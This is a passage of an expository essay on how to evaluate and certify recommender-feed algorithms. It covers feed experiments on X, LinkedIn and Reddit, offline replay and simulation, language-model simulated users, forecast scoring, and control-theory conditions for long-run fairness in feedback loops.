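In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and Zhuravskaya randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, according to Nature Asia (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Some participants had already been using the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one, so the researchers could compare the effect of switching the algorithm on with that of switching it off.

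People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used X more, and their opinions became more conservative. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) lists shifts in their policy priorities and in their views on the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Switching the algorithm off had almost no effect on opinions. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, explains that people kept following these activists after it was off, so part of its influence stayed in their chronological feed.

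This could explain why the Meta trial, which only switched the algorithm off, found no effect. The two trials also covered different platforms and years, which could account for the difference. People had chosen their own feed before the X study, so those who started on the chronological one may have been easier to influence for other reasons. The study found no effect on which party people said they supported. It tested the 2023 algorithm, which X had replaced by the time the results came out in February 2026.

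### Jobs on LinkedIn and news on Reddit

A platform's own tests can show effects that its engineers were not looking for. *A causal test of the strength of weak ties* (Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues, 2022) analyses five years of experiments on the LinkedIn feature that suggests new contacts. The experiments covered more than 20 million people and randomly varied how many close and distant acquaintances the feature suggested. Over the five years, these users made about two billion new connections and started 600,000 new jobs.

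Distant acquaintances were more useful than close ones for changing jobs, but people with almost no contacts in common helped less than those with a moderate number. Adjusting a suggestion feature had therefore changed who got work. As in the CV example, though, one person's new job may be one that somebody else would otherwise have got, so the study is better evidence of who benefits from the feature than of whether it increases employment.

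J. Nathan Matias, who co-wrote the impact assessment paper discussed earlier, tested the loop by trying to change people's behaviour. He ran the experiment with volunteer moderators in Reddit's large world news community. They randomly selected some discussions of articles from unreliable sources and placed a message at the top encouraging readers to check the facts and post links to evidence. The study, published in 2023, covered 1,104 discussions.

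Readers posted more evidence, as the message had asked. They also gave the articles lower scores on average. Although nobody had changed its code, Reddit's algorithm moved the articles down by as much as 25 places on average, enough to take one off the front page.

Because Matias randomised articles rather than readers, he could measure the combined response of readers and the algorithm. The articles could still have affected one another's rankings. When one article falls in a ranking, another takes its place, and if the replacement sometimes came from the comparison group, the experiment would have exaggerated the effect.

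### What outsiders can observe

Most evaluators cannot assign users to different feeds, so they have to observe the system as it is. One method is to create sock-puppet accounts, fake users that follow a script. An evaluator might register an account as a fifteen-year-old, have it watch every dieting clip to the end, and record what the feed shows next. If a second account is identical except that it skips those clips, the difference between the two feeds shows how the algorithm responds to that behaviour.

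In a data donation study, real people give researchers their records, either by downloading their history from the platform or by installing a browser extension, as participants did in the 2026 X study. Platform data are the company's internal logs, which some researchers can get if the company cooperates or the law gives them a right of access.

| Method | What it shows | What it cannot see |
| --- | --- | --- |
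| Sock puppets | How the algorithm responds to a chosen behaviour | How real people react, and how many behave like the script |
| Data donation | What real people saw and did | People who refuse to take part, and posts the feed considered but did not show |
| Platform data | Every user, and potentially every candidate post, score and model version | Moods, sleep, other apps and anything else the company does not record |

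Sock puppets, or scripted accounts, don't capture how people react to what a feed shows them. Within an hour, a scripted account might get a feed in which 60% of clips are about dieting. This would show that the feed can narrow that far, but a real teenager might have become bored after ten minutes. Data donated by users could show how many teenagers watch the way the script does. If 2% do, that is still 20,000 in every million, so the two methods together can give a rough idea of how many teenagers might get such a feed.

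People who donate their data are volunteers, and a teenager hiding an eating disorder may be the least likely to volunteer. A browser extension on a computer also misses what people watch in a phone app. Platform data avoid both problems, but outsiders have to trust that the company's extract is complete. Even with complete logs, researchers cannot tell what would have happened under a different algorithm unless the company randomised something.

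### Whether a null result is evidence of safety

Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that short trials which find no effect do not show that a platform is harmless. One reason they give is interference, where participants with a chronological feed still see posts that friends found through the algorithm and shared. This makes the two arms of the trial more alike and pulls the measured effect towards zero.

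They also point out that the Meta trials removed something people had used for years. Someone who stops using a language app for a week after years of study will remember nearly everything, but that doesn't mean the app taught them nothing. This is called hysteresis, which means that removing a cause does not undo its effect. The X result fits this pattern.

A trial can also mislead if it is too short. Smokers who quit for two weeks become irritable and gain weight, so a two-week trial would make smoking appear to improve mood and reduce weight. Trials on individuals can also miss harms to groups. Changing one person's feed in a thousand can provide little evidence of how an election would be affected if everyone's feed changed.

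A separate complaint is about statistical standards. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) discusses a 2020 trial in which people stopped using Facebook for six weeks. Votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6% among those who stopped. The p-value was 0.015, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur by chance in 1.5% of trials if there were no effect. Correcting for the number of outcomes tested raised the p-value to 0.076, above the usual limit of 0.05, so the researchers treated the result as not significant. Meta had earlier used a looser limit of 0.1 in research on Facebook's benefits to well-being.

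Correcting for multiple comparisons is good practice, because a study that tests twenty outcomes will on average find one "significant" effect by luck. But it is a mistake to read "not significant" as "no effect". Suppose 1,000 teenagers use each of two feeds, and 2% of those using the first and 2.6% of those using the second come to harm. The difference is not significant, but its 95% interval runs from about −0.7 to 1.9 percentage points, so the second feed might be slightly safer or might nearly double the risk. A certifier should check whether the top of that interval is below the limit in the safety claim.

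There is still a serious case for short trials. A regulator considering a ban on engagement ranking needs to know how the ban would affect people who have already used it for years, and a withdrawal trial studies those people. For this question, the effects of past use are part of the situation being studied, not a source of error. Short trials can also find effects, as both X experiments did, so the method does not guarantee a null result. If critics could dismiss every null result by appealing to slow or collective harms, no evidence could count in a platform's favour. Studies without randomisation also need assumptions, which are often harder to check.

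Bak-Coleman and colleagues agree that trials are useful for questions about individuals, such as whether to take a break from social media, and for testing specific changes to a feed. They also do not claim that trials always underestimate effects. In trials, notes correcting misleading posts reduced sharing, but later work found little effect across the platform because most of the sharing had happened before the notes appeared.

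A large trial with a narrow confidence interval can rule out a big effect on individuals over the weeks it lasted, but the critics are right that certifying an algorithm for twelve months of full deployment requires more evidence.

Evaluators can narrow the gap by randomising whole groups, such as schools or online communities, so that friends get the same version. This makes the estimate less precise, because people in a group resemble each other. If a trial covers 40 schools with 50 pupils each, and 5% of the variation in the outcome lies between schools, the standard formula divides the sample size by 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. The 2,000 pupils then give only as much information as about 580 unconnected ones would. Pupils in different schools would still share a model trained on everybody's clicks, unless the platform separated the training data as well.

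## Forecasting how people and algorithms will behave together

Certifying an algorithm for the next twelve months requires both trials and a forecast of how people and the algorithm will keep changing each other. In *Bridging Adaptive Algorithms and the Public Good*, an interview on the Human Centered podcast, Matias discussed Nohemi Gonzalez, a student whom terrorists killed in Paris in 2015. Her family sued Google, alleging that YouTube's algorithm had promoted Islamic State videos and made such attacks more likely. The US Supreme Court resolved the case without deciding who is responsible for an algorithm's recommendations. Matias said scientists could not have told the court whether YouTube could have foreseen or prevented the harm.

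### Matias's programme

Matias's 2023 comment in *Nature* proposed a science to fill this gap. According to the University of Auckland's summary, researchers would classify the patterns that people and algorithms produce together, explain them, forecast them, and develop interventions with the communities affected. If feeds were narrowing onto dieting clips, for example, researchers would classify the pattern by defining it well enough to count it. To explain it, they would find out how much of the narrowing comes from teenagers' tastes and how much from the ranking. They would also forecast how many feeds will narrow next month and develop interventions to reduce that number.

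A forecast can work without an explanation. Matias told Human Centered that his team had found a correlation between Reddit's recommender promoting a discussion and the rate of harassment in it, and was using this to build an early warning. Promotion may bring in hostile strangers, or Reddit may promote discussions that are already heated. A warning is useful either way, but a moderator who wants to prevent harassment by getting discussions demoted needs to know which is true. In *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science*, Hofman, Watts and colleagues (2021) treat how far research identifies causes and how seriously it tests predictions as two separate dimensions. A certifier needs both identified causes and tested predictions, because the operator will keep changing the system.

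Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Monitoring, Forecasting, and Intervening on Feedback Loops in Human-Algorithm Behavior* describes a $530,000 grant to Matias's team that runs until September 2027. The grant funds a roadmap for the field, forecasts of harassment and of helpful responses to it, and tests of interventions. Matias's *Research Publications* lists work up to 2026, but no title mentions a harassment forecast, so it is too early to judge the forecasts.

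*Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) proposes a parallel science of groups in which people and machines interact. Its main claim is that nobody can deduce what such a group will do from the behaviour of the people or the machines alone. The paper leaves out recommender systems, but the claim applies to them too. In some experiments, people cooperated more when their group included a few undercover bots that always cooperated. When people could identify the bots, mixed groups did no better than groups of humans, a difference nobody could have found by reading the bots' code.

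### Six patterns

For the first step, classification, Matias and Wright name six patterns.

| Pattern | What happens | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcing | A personalised algorithm makes someone's behaviour more like their own past behaviour | A phone keyboard suggests familiar words, and the owner's writing becomes less creative |
| Herding | People flock to what is already popular | A harassment mob grows as a site promotes its posts |
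| Suppressing | The algorithm learns to hide an opportunity or a group's interests | An advertising system shows women fewer job adverts |
| Clustering | The algorithm groups strangers who behave alike | A site leads people with hateful interests to one another |
| Dividing | Groups grow more separate and more hostile | Political camps stop understanding each other |
| Optimising | The algorithm steers people towards behaviour that benefits others at their expense | Uber nudges drivers to take fewer breaks |

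Most of the patterns can also do good. Herding helped spread the Black Lives Matter protests, and clustering can bring together people with the same illness.

The pattern names describe outcomes, whereas the five feedback loops of Pagan and colleagues describe where a decision has its effect. One outcome can have several causes. People may herd because they see how many others liked a song, or because the site puts popular songs at the top. Hiding the counts would help only in the first case. The patterns also overlap, and there is no standard for how much herding is a lot. Matias and Wright accept that nobody fully understands how the patterns arise. The list is a reasonable guide to what an evaluator should look for, but it is not yet enough to make a forecast.

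### Replaying old logs

The simplest way to forecast how a new algorithm will perform is to run it on records of past visits. These records contain no responses to anything the old algorithm did not show, so Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) used visits to Yahoo's front page in which the site had picked an article at random (*Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*).

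In their method, called replay, an evaluator runs the new algorithm on the logged visits one at a time. If the algorithm picks the article that the visitor saw, the evaluator keeps the visit, counts any click and lets the algorithm learn from it. Otherwise the evaluator discards the visit without updating the algorithm. Because the site chose articles at random, the remaining visits are a fair sample. With 20 articles, about one visit in 20 remains, so Yahoo's log of 40 million visits from ten days in November 2009 would leave about two million.

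Li and colleagues proved that replay gives every possible history the same probability as live use would, if visits are independent draws from an unchanging population. They also ran three learning algorithms on live traffic and replayed them over the same days. Yahoo's business rules sometimes forced an article onto the page, which changed the live click rates, so they divided each algorithm's replayed click rate by its live one and checked whether the ratios were similar across algorithms. The slope relating two algorithms' daily ratios was 1.019 over 16 days in 2009. In a comparison with a more complex algorithm over 18 days in 2010, it was 1.113. Slopes close to 1 suggest that replay misjudged the algorithms by similar proportions and so ranked them correctly.

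This is good evidence for choosing between algorithms but weaker evidence for certifying one. The size of the daily error was unpredictable, so replay could not have shown whether a click rate would stay below a fixed limit. The replay also covered the same days as the live test, so the comparison did not test a forecast.

During replay, the algorithm learns, but people's recorded behaviour stays fixed. If a new feed would give a teenager a taste for dieting clips after two months, the old logs would not contain the clicks that followed. Some content also should not be shown at random. A news site can show random headlines, but no platform should show teenagers random self-harm clips to improve its forecasts.

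Most logs are not random, so evaluators reweight them. Suppose the old system showed a clip on 1% of visits and the new one would show it on 50%. Each logged click on that clip then counts 50 times, and one chance click can distort the whole estimate. Capping the weight at 10 makes the estimate steadier, but the clip then counts for only a fifth of what it should. In *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (2018), Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues at the advertising company Criteo found the standard versions of this compromise unsatisfactory for personalised recommendations. They built an estimator that models the error that capping causes, and compared several estimators' results with those of real A/B tests.

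### From offline scores to live results

Many developers use a cruder test. They hide part of a log of user behaviour, measure how well each new algorithm predicts the hidden part, and assume that the one with the best score will also do best with live users. This assumption has held in some cases and failed in others.

*Towards Effective Research-Paper Recommender Systems and User Modeling based on Mind Maps* (2017) describes an offline test that predicted results with real users badly. Recommending papers by the words they contained looked five to fifteen times as effective as recommending them by their citations, but with real users it was only slightly better. *Off-line vs. On-line Evaluation of Recommender Systems in Small E-commerce* (2018) describes two other studies. Garcin and colleagues found that the best methods for recommending news in offline tests were not the best in live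 tests, while Rossetti and colleagues found that offline and live rankings of methods for recommending films were similar, with some exceptions.

Part of the problem is missing data. An offline test counts a recommendation as wrong if the user never clicked on it, even if the user never saw it and would have liked it. Tian (2020), in *Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results*, simulated such gaps and found that an offline test can rate a recommender that only shows popular items above one with perfect information about every user's tastes. A certifier might then reject a real improvement. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026) compared rankings based on sparse data with rankings based on much fuller feedback, and found that how well they agreed depended strongly on the dataset and the test design.

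The most encouraging result comes from *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (Wilm and Normann, 2025), a study at the German online shop OTTO. Wilm and Normann built one model that could favour clicks or purchases to different degrees. They showed each of five versions to a random fifth of the shop's users for two weeks in 2024, for a total of about 26.5 million impressions. Their offline score for clicks measured how often the item a shopper clicked next was among the model's top 20 suggestions. A version that scored 1% higher got about 0.9% more clicks, with a 95% interval of 0.87% to 0.93%. The offline score for purchases also predicted purchases per click, but less precisely, with an interval for the slope of 0.33 to 2.19.

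The narrow interval for clicks makes the relationship look more general than it is. The comparison used a huge number of impressions but covered only five versions of one model in one shop. Wilm and Normann also had predicted only the direction of the slope, and they estimated its size from the live results.

*A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi and Ushiku, 2026) shows that a live A/B test can pick the worse algorithm more often than an offline test does. The two arms of an A/B test contain different people, so chance differences between the groups affect the comparison. An offline test scores both algorithms on the same people, which cancels out much of this chance variation.

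Suppose algorithm A is truly one percentage point better than B. In an A/B test that measures each with an independent standard error of one point, B will look better about 24% of the time. In an offline test with a standard error of 1.5 points, but a correlation of 0.9 between the two errors, B will look better only about 7% of the time. The offline test loses this advantage when an evaluator compares a single algorithm with a fixed limit, as a certifier must, because there is no second error to cancel the first.

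### Simulated platforms

Simulators include the feedback between users and the algorithm, which replay leaves out. The evaluator writes rules for how users choose and how their tastes change, then runs the algorithm on these artificial users for as many rounds as needed. Matias and Wright mention two general tools, RecSim and T-RECS. They say the value of a simulation, like that of any other laboratory research, depends on how realistic it is.

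*Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020) tested eleven algorithms in six simulated environments. It found that offline scores can be a good guide to how well an algorithm later serves its users. But those users were also simulated, so the study didn't test whether the scores predict how well an algorithm serves real people. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of forecasts from RecSim or T-RECS with what later happened on a live platform.

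*The Dynamics of Recommender Systems* (Krauth, 2022) simulates how creators would adapt to a new algorithm, an effect that small A/B tests miss. This "pre-deployment audit" assumes that creators want as much exposure as possible and works out what they would make. In tests with film and music data, simulated creators converged on content with broad appeal when the algorithm explored more. More complex models rewarded films that suited men better than women. An operator could run such an audit before release, and the results are specific enough to check afterwards. However, real creators have motives other than exposure.

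Simulation is more convincing as a way to find out which assumptions matter. If the dieting feed stays within its limit for every plausible response by teenagers, the evaluator doesn't need to know their exact response. But if it stays within the limit only when they respond weakly, the evaluator next needs to measure how strongly they respond.

### Language models as users

Some researchers now replace the written rules with a language model. They might tell it to act as a fifteen-year-old who likes cooking and gets bored easily, show it a feed and ask what it would watch. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) calls these simulated users more flexible than rule-based ones but says most leave out a person's wider situation. A real teenager may watch different clips when alone at midnight than when on a bus with friends.

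*Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) proposes several criteria for simulated users, including whether they match both real distributions and real causal responses. A simulator could meet the first of these but not the second if, for example, it reproduced the two hours a day that teenagers spend on a feed but wrongly predicted how that time changes when the ranking changes.

The evidence so far suggests that language models partly match human behaviour. *SR-Agent* (2026) cites tests by Yoon and colleagues in which models deviated systematically from people when choosing items, expressing preferences and giving feedback in conversations about recommendations. *Mirroring Users* (2025) attributes such failures to models relying too much on general knowledge, and reports a significantly better match after training on real users' feedback.

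Researchers give simulated users separate traits, such as what they like and how long they browse. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) found that the browsing trait also changed what simulated users engaged with, which distorted the satisfaction scores. An evaluator who made simulated teenagers browse for longer, to study heavy use, might accidentally change their tastes and blame the feed, and would not see the mistake in an average satisfaction score.

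According to *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), direct comparisons between simulated and human users in interactive settings were still scarce. Even if simulated users closely matched human users today, that would not show that a model can predict how people will change after six months with a feed that does not yet exist. If an operator trains its recommender on simulated feedback, as a system called RecoWorld does, the recommender may also learn to exploit the simulator's errors, and a safety test with the same simulator would miss those errors.

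### Eight histories of the same songs

Even with a perfect model of each person, we might not be able to predict what a whole platform will do. The Music Lab experiment, which Matias and Wright cite as evidence of herding, is the best demonstration of this. Salganik, Dodds and Watts published it in 2006 as *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. Their website let 14,341 people listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero.

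The choices of people who saw no counts measured each song's appeal. Appealing songs generally did better in the eight worlds, and the best seldom did badly, but the results for most songs varied widely. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", by 52metro, which ranked 26th for appeal but came first in one world and 40th in another. A song in the top five for appeal had only about a 50% chance of finishing in a world's top five.

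In a second version, the website listed songs by number of downloads instead of scattering them across the page. The gap between hits and flops grew, and so did the differences between worlds. Ranking by popularity therefore made success less predictable. A real platform has only one history, so an evaluator who watched "Lockdown" reach number one would naturally conclude that listeners loved it.

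### What an urn can predict

The Pólya urn, a model from probability theory, shows how equal items can end up with very different numbers of clicks. Two items start with one click each, and each new click goes to an item with a probability equal to its share of the clicks so far. Either item is equally likely to get the first new click. If item A gets it, A has two of the three clicks and a 2/3 chance of getting the next one. A therefore gets both of the first two new clicks with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. By the same reasoning, item B gets both with probability 1/3, so the probability that each item gets one is also 1/3.

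The three results are equally likely, and this pattern continues. When the items have 100 clicks between them, every split from 1–99 to 99–1 has probability 1/99. In the long run, A's share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. It ends above 90% in a tenth of runs and below 10% in another tenth, so one of the items ends above 90% in a fifth of runs.

The items are identical, so nobody can predict at the start which one will win, but the distribution of results is known exactly. If a platform has 1,000 separate pairs like this, about 200 will end with one item above 90%, and almost always between 175 and 225 will. A certifier could use that figure to judge a limit on how many items dominate.

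The average across runs is a poor guide to how any one run will end. A's average share is 50%, but most runs end far from an even split. Li and colleagues give an extreme case in which the first visit determines, as if by a coin toss, whether an algorithm will always show a good article or always a bad one. The algorithm's average score is 0.5, but every run scores zero or one.

The winner also becomes predictable fairly soon. If A has 90 of the first 100 clicks, its final share will probably be between 83% and 95%. An operator who monitors the early clicks can therefore estimate the final split while there is still time to intervene. The operator can also set the ranking to treat each item as though it started with ten clicks, which reduces the chance that either ends with more than 90% of the clicks from one in five to less than one in 100,000.

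But these figures depend on exposure rising exactly in proportion to clicks. If it rose with the square of the clicks, one item would eventually get almost all the exposure in every run. If it rose with the square root, each item's share would drift towards half. A forecaster therefore has to measure this relationship on the actual platform, and measure it again whenever the operator changes the ranking.

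### Instagram's search restrictions

Unlike the urn, whose rule never changes, people may change their behaviour in response to attempts to control it. In 2012 Instagram responded to advocacy groups by restricting searches for content that promoted self-harm and eating disorders. According to Matias and Wright, who cite a 2016 study by Chancellor and colleagues, people promoting this content adapted and gained popularity. They used altered spellings, such as "#thyghgapp" for "thigh gap", which appears in the study's title.

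A forecast based on old search logs would have predicted fewer people finding the restricted terms, and it might well have been right. But it would have missed the respelling, because nobody had a reason to respell a term before Instagram restricted it. An evaluator who counted only restricted terms would have recorded a success while the harmful content spread under other names. These communities might have grown even without the restrictions, but the restrictions clearly did not stop the content.

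Some evasion of the word filter was predictable, because people who want to reach each other have an obvious reason to get round it, although nobody could have listed the spellings in advance. A sensible test would have tracked eating-disorder content by its meaning or images as well as its tags. Instagram could then have compared the growth of that content with a forecast that allowed for evasion.

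### Whether general knowledge is possible

Matias and Wright cite the geographer Rob Kitchin for the view that general knowledge of how to change algorithms' behaviour may be unattainable. Companies and users keep altering these systems, and a lesson from one platform may not hold on another, or on the same one a year later.

*How Citizen Science is Helping to Improve Human-Algorithm Behavior* (Matias, 2023) describes the Panzagar campaign, which encouraged peaceful speech on Facebook in Myanmar. Its organisers said that the ranking algorithm counted their messages as a sign that hateful posts were popular, and showed those posts to more people. Reddit's moderators feared that their fact-checking messages would promote unreliable articles in the same way, but in the field experiment described earlier, those articles fell in the ranking. A general rule that replying to harmful posts promotes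 them would therefore have been wrong on Reddit.

This supports Kitchin's doubt about simple rules, but some findings may still carry over to other platforms. The two cases may differ because Reddit users could vote an article down, and the fact-checks led fewer of them to vote it up. Researchers can test this explanation and, if it is right, use it to predict which other platforms will behave like Reddit.

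Forecasts of distributions and warning signs can be useful without predicting every outcome correctly. We can predict that ranking songs by popularity will make their success more unequal without knowing which song will win. A warning can also be useful even if it is often wrong. Suppose that harassment breaks out in 200 of 10,000 discussions, and that a warning system flags 1,000 discussions, 100 of which contain harassment. Nine in ten flags are false alarms, but a moderator who reads only flagged discussions will find harassment five times as often as one who reads discussions at random.

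Kitchin's doubt applies most strongly to the most demanding parts of certification. The urn formula is general, but the relationship between clicks and exposure is specific to one platform at one time. The most plausible kind of general knowledge is a method for measuring such relationships and forecasting from them. Nobody has yet shown that such a method works for large platforms.

### Scoring a forecast

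Researchers could settle much of this argument by registering forecasts before the outcomes are known and then scoring them. Each forecast would state the platform, period, quantity and probability, and registration would prevent anyone from quietly dropping the failures. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) did something similar for a narrower question in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact, and Aligned*. They registered a theory of when people can predict a feed's ranking, then tested it on 1,250 people and 25 algorithms.

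Participants saw a ranked feed of political posts and had to say which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. According to the theory being tested, they would succeed only if the algorithm followed a single concept that they recognised and applied in the same way as the algorithm. Accuracy was highest when all these conditions were met and close to chance when any of them was not, even if the algorithm's code was simple. The results support a general theory that the experiment could have refuted. But the algorithms did not learn from the participants, so the experiment left out the hard part of forecasting an adaptive system.

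Forecasters next need to score their forecasts on platforms they didn't use to develop them. OTTO's slope of 0.9 would be much stronger evidence if somebody used it to predict clicks at another shop and published the prediction before the launch.

A forecast should also beat a simple baseline, such as "next month will be like this month". In the dieting feed with a slope of 0.5, viewing rises from 3 clips in the second month to 3.5 in the third, so this baseline is wrong by half a clip just as the feed passes its limit of 3.2. By the eighth month it is wrong by less than 0.02. If a researcher averages the errors over a long, quiet period, the baseline will look almost as accurate as a model of the feedback. Forecasters should report their errors for the months after a change separately.

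The usual measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (one if the event happens, zero if not), so lower scores are better. If a fifth of urns end with one item above 90%, a forecaster who gives each urn a 20% chance of doing so will score 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16 on average, and one who says it never happens will score 0.2. Somebody who knows only that it happened in a fifth of past runs will also score 0.16, so the theory does not improve the forecast until the ranking changes and the past runs no longer apply.

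Warnings are harder to score because a good one may prevent the event it predicts. If moderators calm every discussion that the system flags, the system will appear to raise only false alarms. With the community's consent, researchers could withhold a random selection of warnings and compare those discussions with the other flagged discussions. This would measure both the accuracy of the warnings and the benefit of acting on them. Withholding warnings about suicide would be wrong, so some forecasts cannot be tested this way.

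Testing forecasts of rare failures takes many cases. To show with 95% confidence that a platform's yearly chance of breaching its limit is below 5%, an evaluator would need 59 independent platform-years without a breach, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. There are too few large platforms for that, and they copy one another's designs, so their failures are not independent. Forecasters will have to build their track record mostly on smaller, more frequent events, such as weekly changes in exposure within particular communities. A certifier would then have to assume that a method that predicts those changes well also predicts rare breaches well.

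## Long-run guarantees from control theory

A certifier who cannot wait for 59 platform-years without a breach could instead try to prove something about the system's long-run behaviour. Control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, has methods for this. An engineer models the whole feedback loop, including the people in it, and works out how it will behave on average. *Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI* (Zhou, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) applies these methods to algorithms that make decisions about people.

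### One pass and many passes

In their model, an algorithm broadcasts an output, such as a scorecard for loans. Users respond at random, with probabilities that depend on the output and on private facts such as their income. A filter then summarizes their actions, for example by adding them up or averaging them over time. After a delay, the operator retrains the algorithm on this summary, and the loop starts again. The algorithm may never receive data on what any one person did.

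Because users keep acting at random, this loop may never reach performative stability, where retraining returns the same model. Its averages can still converge. Zhou and colleagues use these averages to distinguish between two ideas from American civil rights law.

Equal treatment concerns one pass through the loop. Everyone gets the same information and ends up with the same result, or at least everyone who shares a relevant attribute such as income does. Equal impact concerns repeated passes. If yᵢ(k) is user i's action at step k (say, 1 for repaying a loan and 0 for not repaying), the user's long-run average is

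r̄ᵢ = the limit of (yᵢ(0) + yᵢ(1) + … + yᵢ(k)) / (k + 1) as k grows

Equal impact requires that this limit exists for every user, does not depend on how the loop started, and is the same for everyone.

Equal treatment can conflict with equal outcomes in the long run. Suppose a lender offers $50,000 to anyone who has never defaulted. This treats people equally, but a group with lower incomes will default more often and gradually lose access to credit. If the lender instead offers three times a person's salary, the poorer group gets smaller loans, but more of its members may repay them and build a good credit history.

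Equal impact requires ergodicity, which means that long-run averages exist and do not depend on where the system started. The Pólya urn in the previous section lacks this property, because early luck largely determines each item's final share of clicks. Fioravanti, Mareček and colleagues (2017), in *On Classical Control and Smart Cities*, give a simpler example. Two users share one resource, such as a weekly interview slot. A controller measures the gap between the number of users who have the slot and the target of one, and each user switches between having it and not having it with a probability of half that gap. Once exactly one user has the slot, the gap is zero and neither user switches again. The total then meets the target every week, but one user's long-run average is 1 and the other's is 0.

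In an ergodic loop, each applicant's long-run average is predictable, but the impact can still be unequal. For example, one applicant might make the shortlist in 30% of weeks and another in 10%, whatever the starting point.

### Contraction on average

We can test whether a loop's starting point has a lasting effect by comparing two hypothetical copies of a platform that differ only in their history. Dieting clips make up 50% of a teenager's feed in one copy and 10% in the other, a gap of 40 percentage points. Both copies then go through the same random updates. One kind of update halves the gap, and the other multiplies it by 1.2.

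A loop contracts on average if, for every pair of starting states, the mean factor by which an update multiplies the gap between them stays below some number C less than 1. If one update halves the gap with probability 0.7 and another stretches it by a factor of 1.2 with probability 0.3, the mean factor is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.71. An initial gap of 40 points then falls on average to 28.4 after one update and to 1.3 after ten. With probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, the mean factor is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.2 = 1.06, so the condition fails.

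A loop can fail this test and still have long-run behaviour that does not depend on where it started. *On the Ergodic Control of Ensembles* (Fioravanti, Mareček and colleagues, 2018) uses a 1988 theorem that averages the logarithms of the factors, which is an easier condition to meet. The two conditions give different results in the middle row of this table. The last column assumes that each update occurs exactly as often as its probability implies.

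| Chance of halving | Chance of stretching | Mean factor | Average logarithm | Share of the gap left after 100 updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.71 | −0.43 | Practically none |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.025 | −0.04 | 2.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.06 | +0.01 | 206% |

In the middle row, the gap shrinks in a typical run, but a few runs with many stretching updates raise the mean factor above 1.

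The theorem has two further conditions, because copies in different states may not draw the same updates. The probability of each update must vary smoothly with the state and stay above some fixed positive number. The firm that stopped hiring from a college after a few bad recruits violates the second condition, since the college's chance of another hire is zero. If the firm always interviewed a few of the college's graduates, the effect of early bad luck could fade. Such exploration is therefore nearly a precondition for any long-run guarantee about hiring.

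Zhou and colleagues point out that decisions such as "approve" or "refuse" break the smoothness condition, so for these they use a condition on a graph. The graph has a dot for every combination of users' states and an arrow wherever one combination can lead to another. If the arrows give a route from every dot to every other, a steady long-run distribution exists. If any dot can also reach any other in the same fixed number of steps, the distribution is unique and the loop approaches it from any starting point. The graph for 1,000 households would be too large to draw, but it is enough to check each household's own possible moves. The algorithm and the filter must also gradually forget old data.

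### Controllers that never forget

A proportional controller reacts to the current error, so a proportional thermostat heats a room harder the colder it is. An integral controller reacts to the running total of all past errors. Engineers like integral control because it removes small, persistent errors. As long as the room is slightly too cold, the total keeps growing, and so does the heating.

Once the error reaches zero, however, the total stays at whatever value it has. Two copies of a loop could start with totals of 50 and −50, both reach zero error, and still have totals far apart. Their users would then receive different signals indefinitely. In the 2018 paper, Fioravanti and colleagues proved that a loop with integral control cannot be ergodic in the sense required here. The proof assumes that users choose from a finite set of actions, that the probability of each action varies continuously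 with the signal, that the filter averages over a fixed window, and that all the numbers are rational, as they are on a digital computer. They admit that some of them had used integral control in earlier work on emissions from hybrid cars.

They also simulated ten users, with a target of five active at a time. When the signal was high, five of the users were each active with probability 0.97 and the other five with probability 0.03. When it was low, the probabilities were 0.02 and 0.98. The expected number of active users was five in both cases. In 2,000 runs, the controller with integral action kept the total on target on average. But after 1,000 steps, whether a particular user was likely to be active still depended on the controller's starting value, which an auditor who checked only the total would have missed.

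A "lag" controller, which lets the accumulated total fade by 1% per step, solved this problem. The influence of the starting conditions halves about every 69 steps, so almost none of it remained by the end. However, the controller also caused the number of active users to settle slightly off target.

A job platform could face the same choice. It might use integral control to hold women's share of all shortlists at exactly 40%, and pass every audit of that share, while each woman's chances depended on a setting from years before. Other kinds of memory matter too. A ranking based on lifetime clicks never discards its first clicks, whereas X's retrieval model uses only a person's last 128 engagements. (Even then, the person's habits and the retrained model may preserve the effect of older ones.)

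An evaluator has to look at a controller's equations, because its name may not reveal how much its output depends on the past. *Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank* (2020) describes FairCo as a proportional controller that adjusts a ranking to even out the exposure of different groups. But the error that FairCo corrects is a disparity built up over earlier rankings.

### Nineteen years of simulated mortgages

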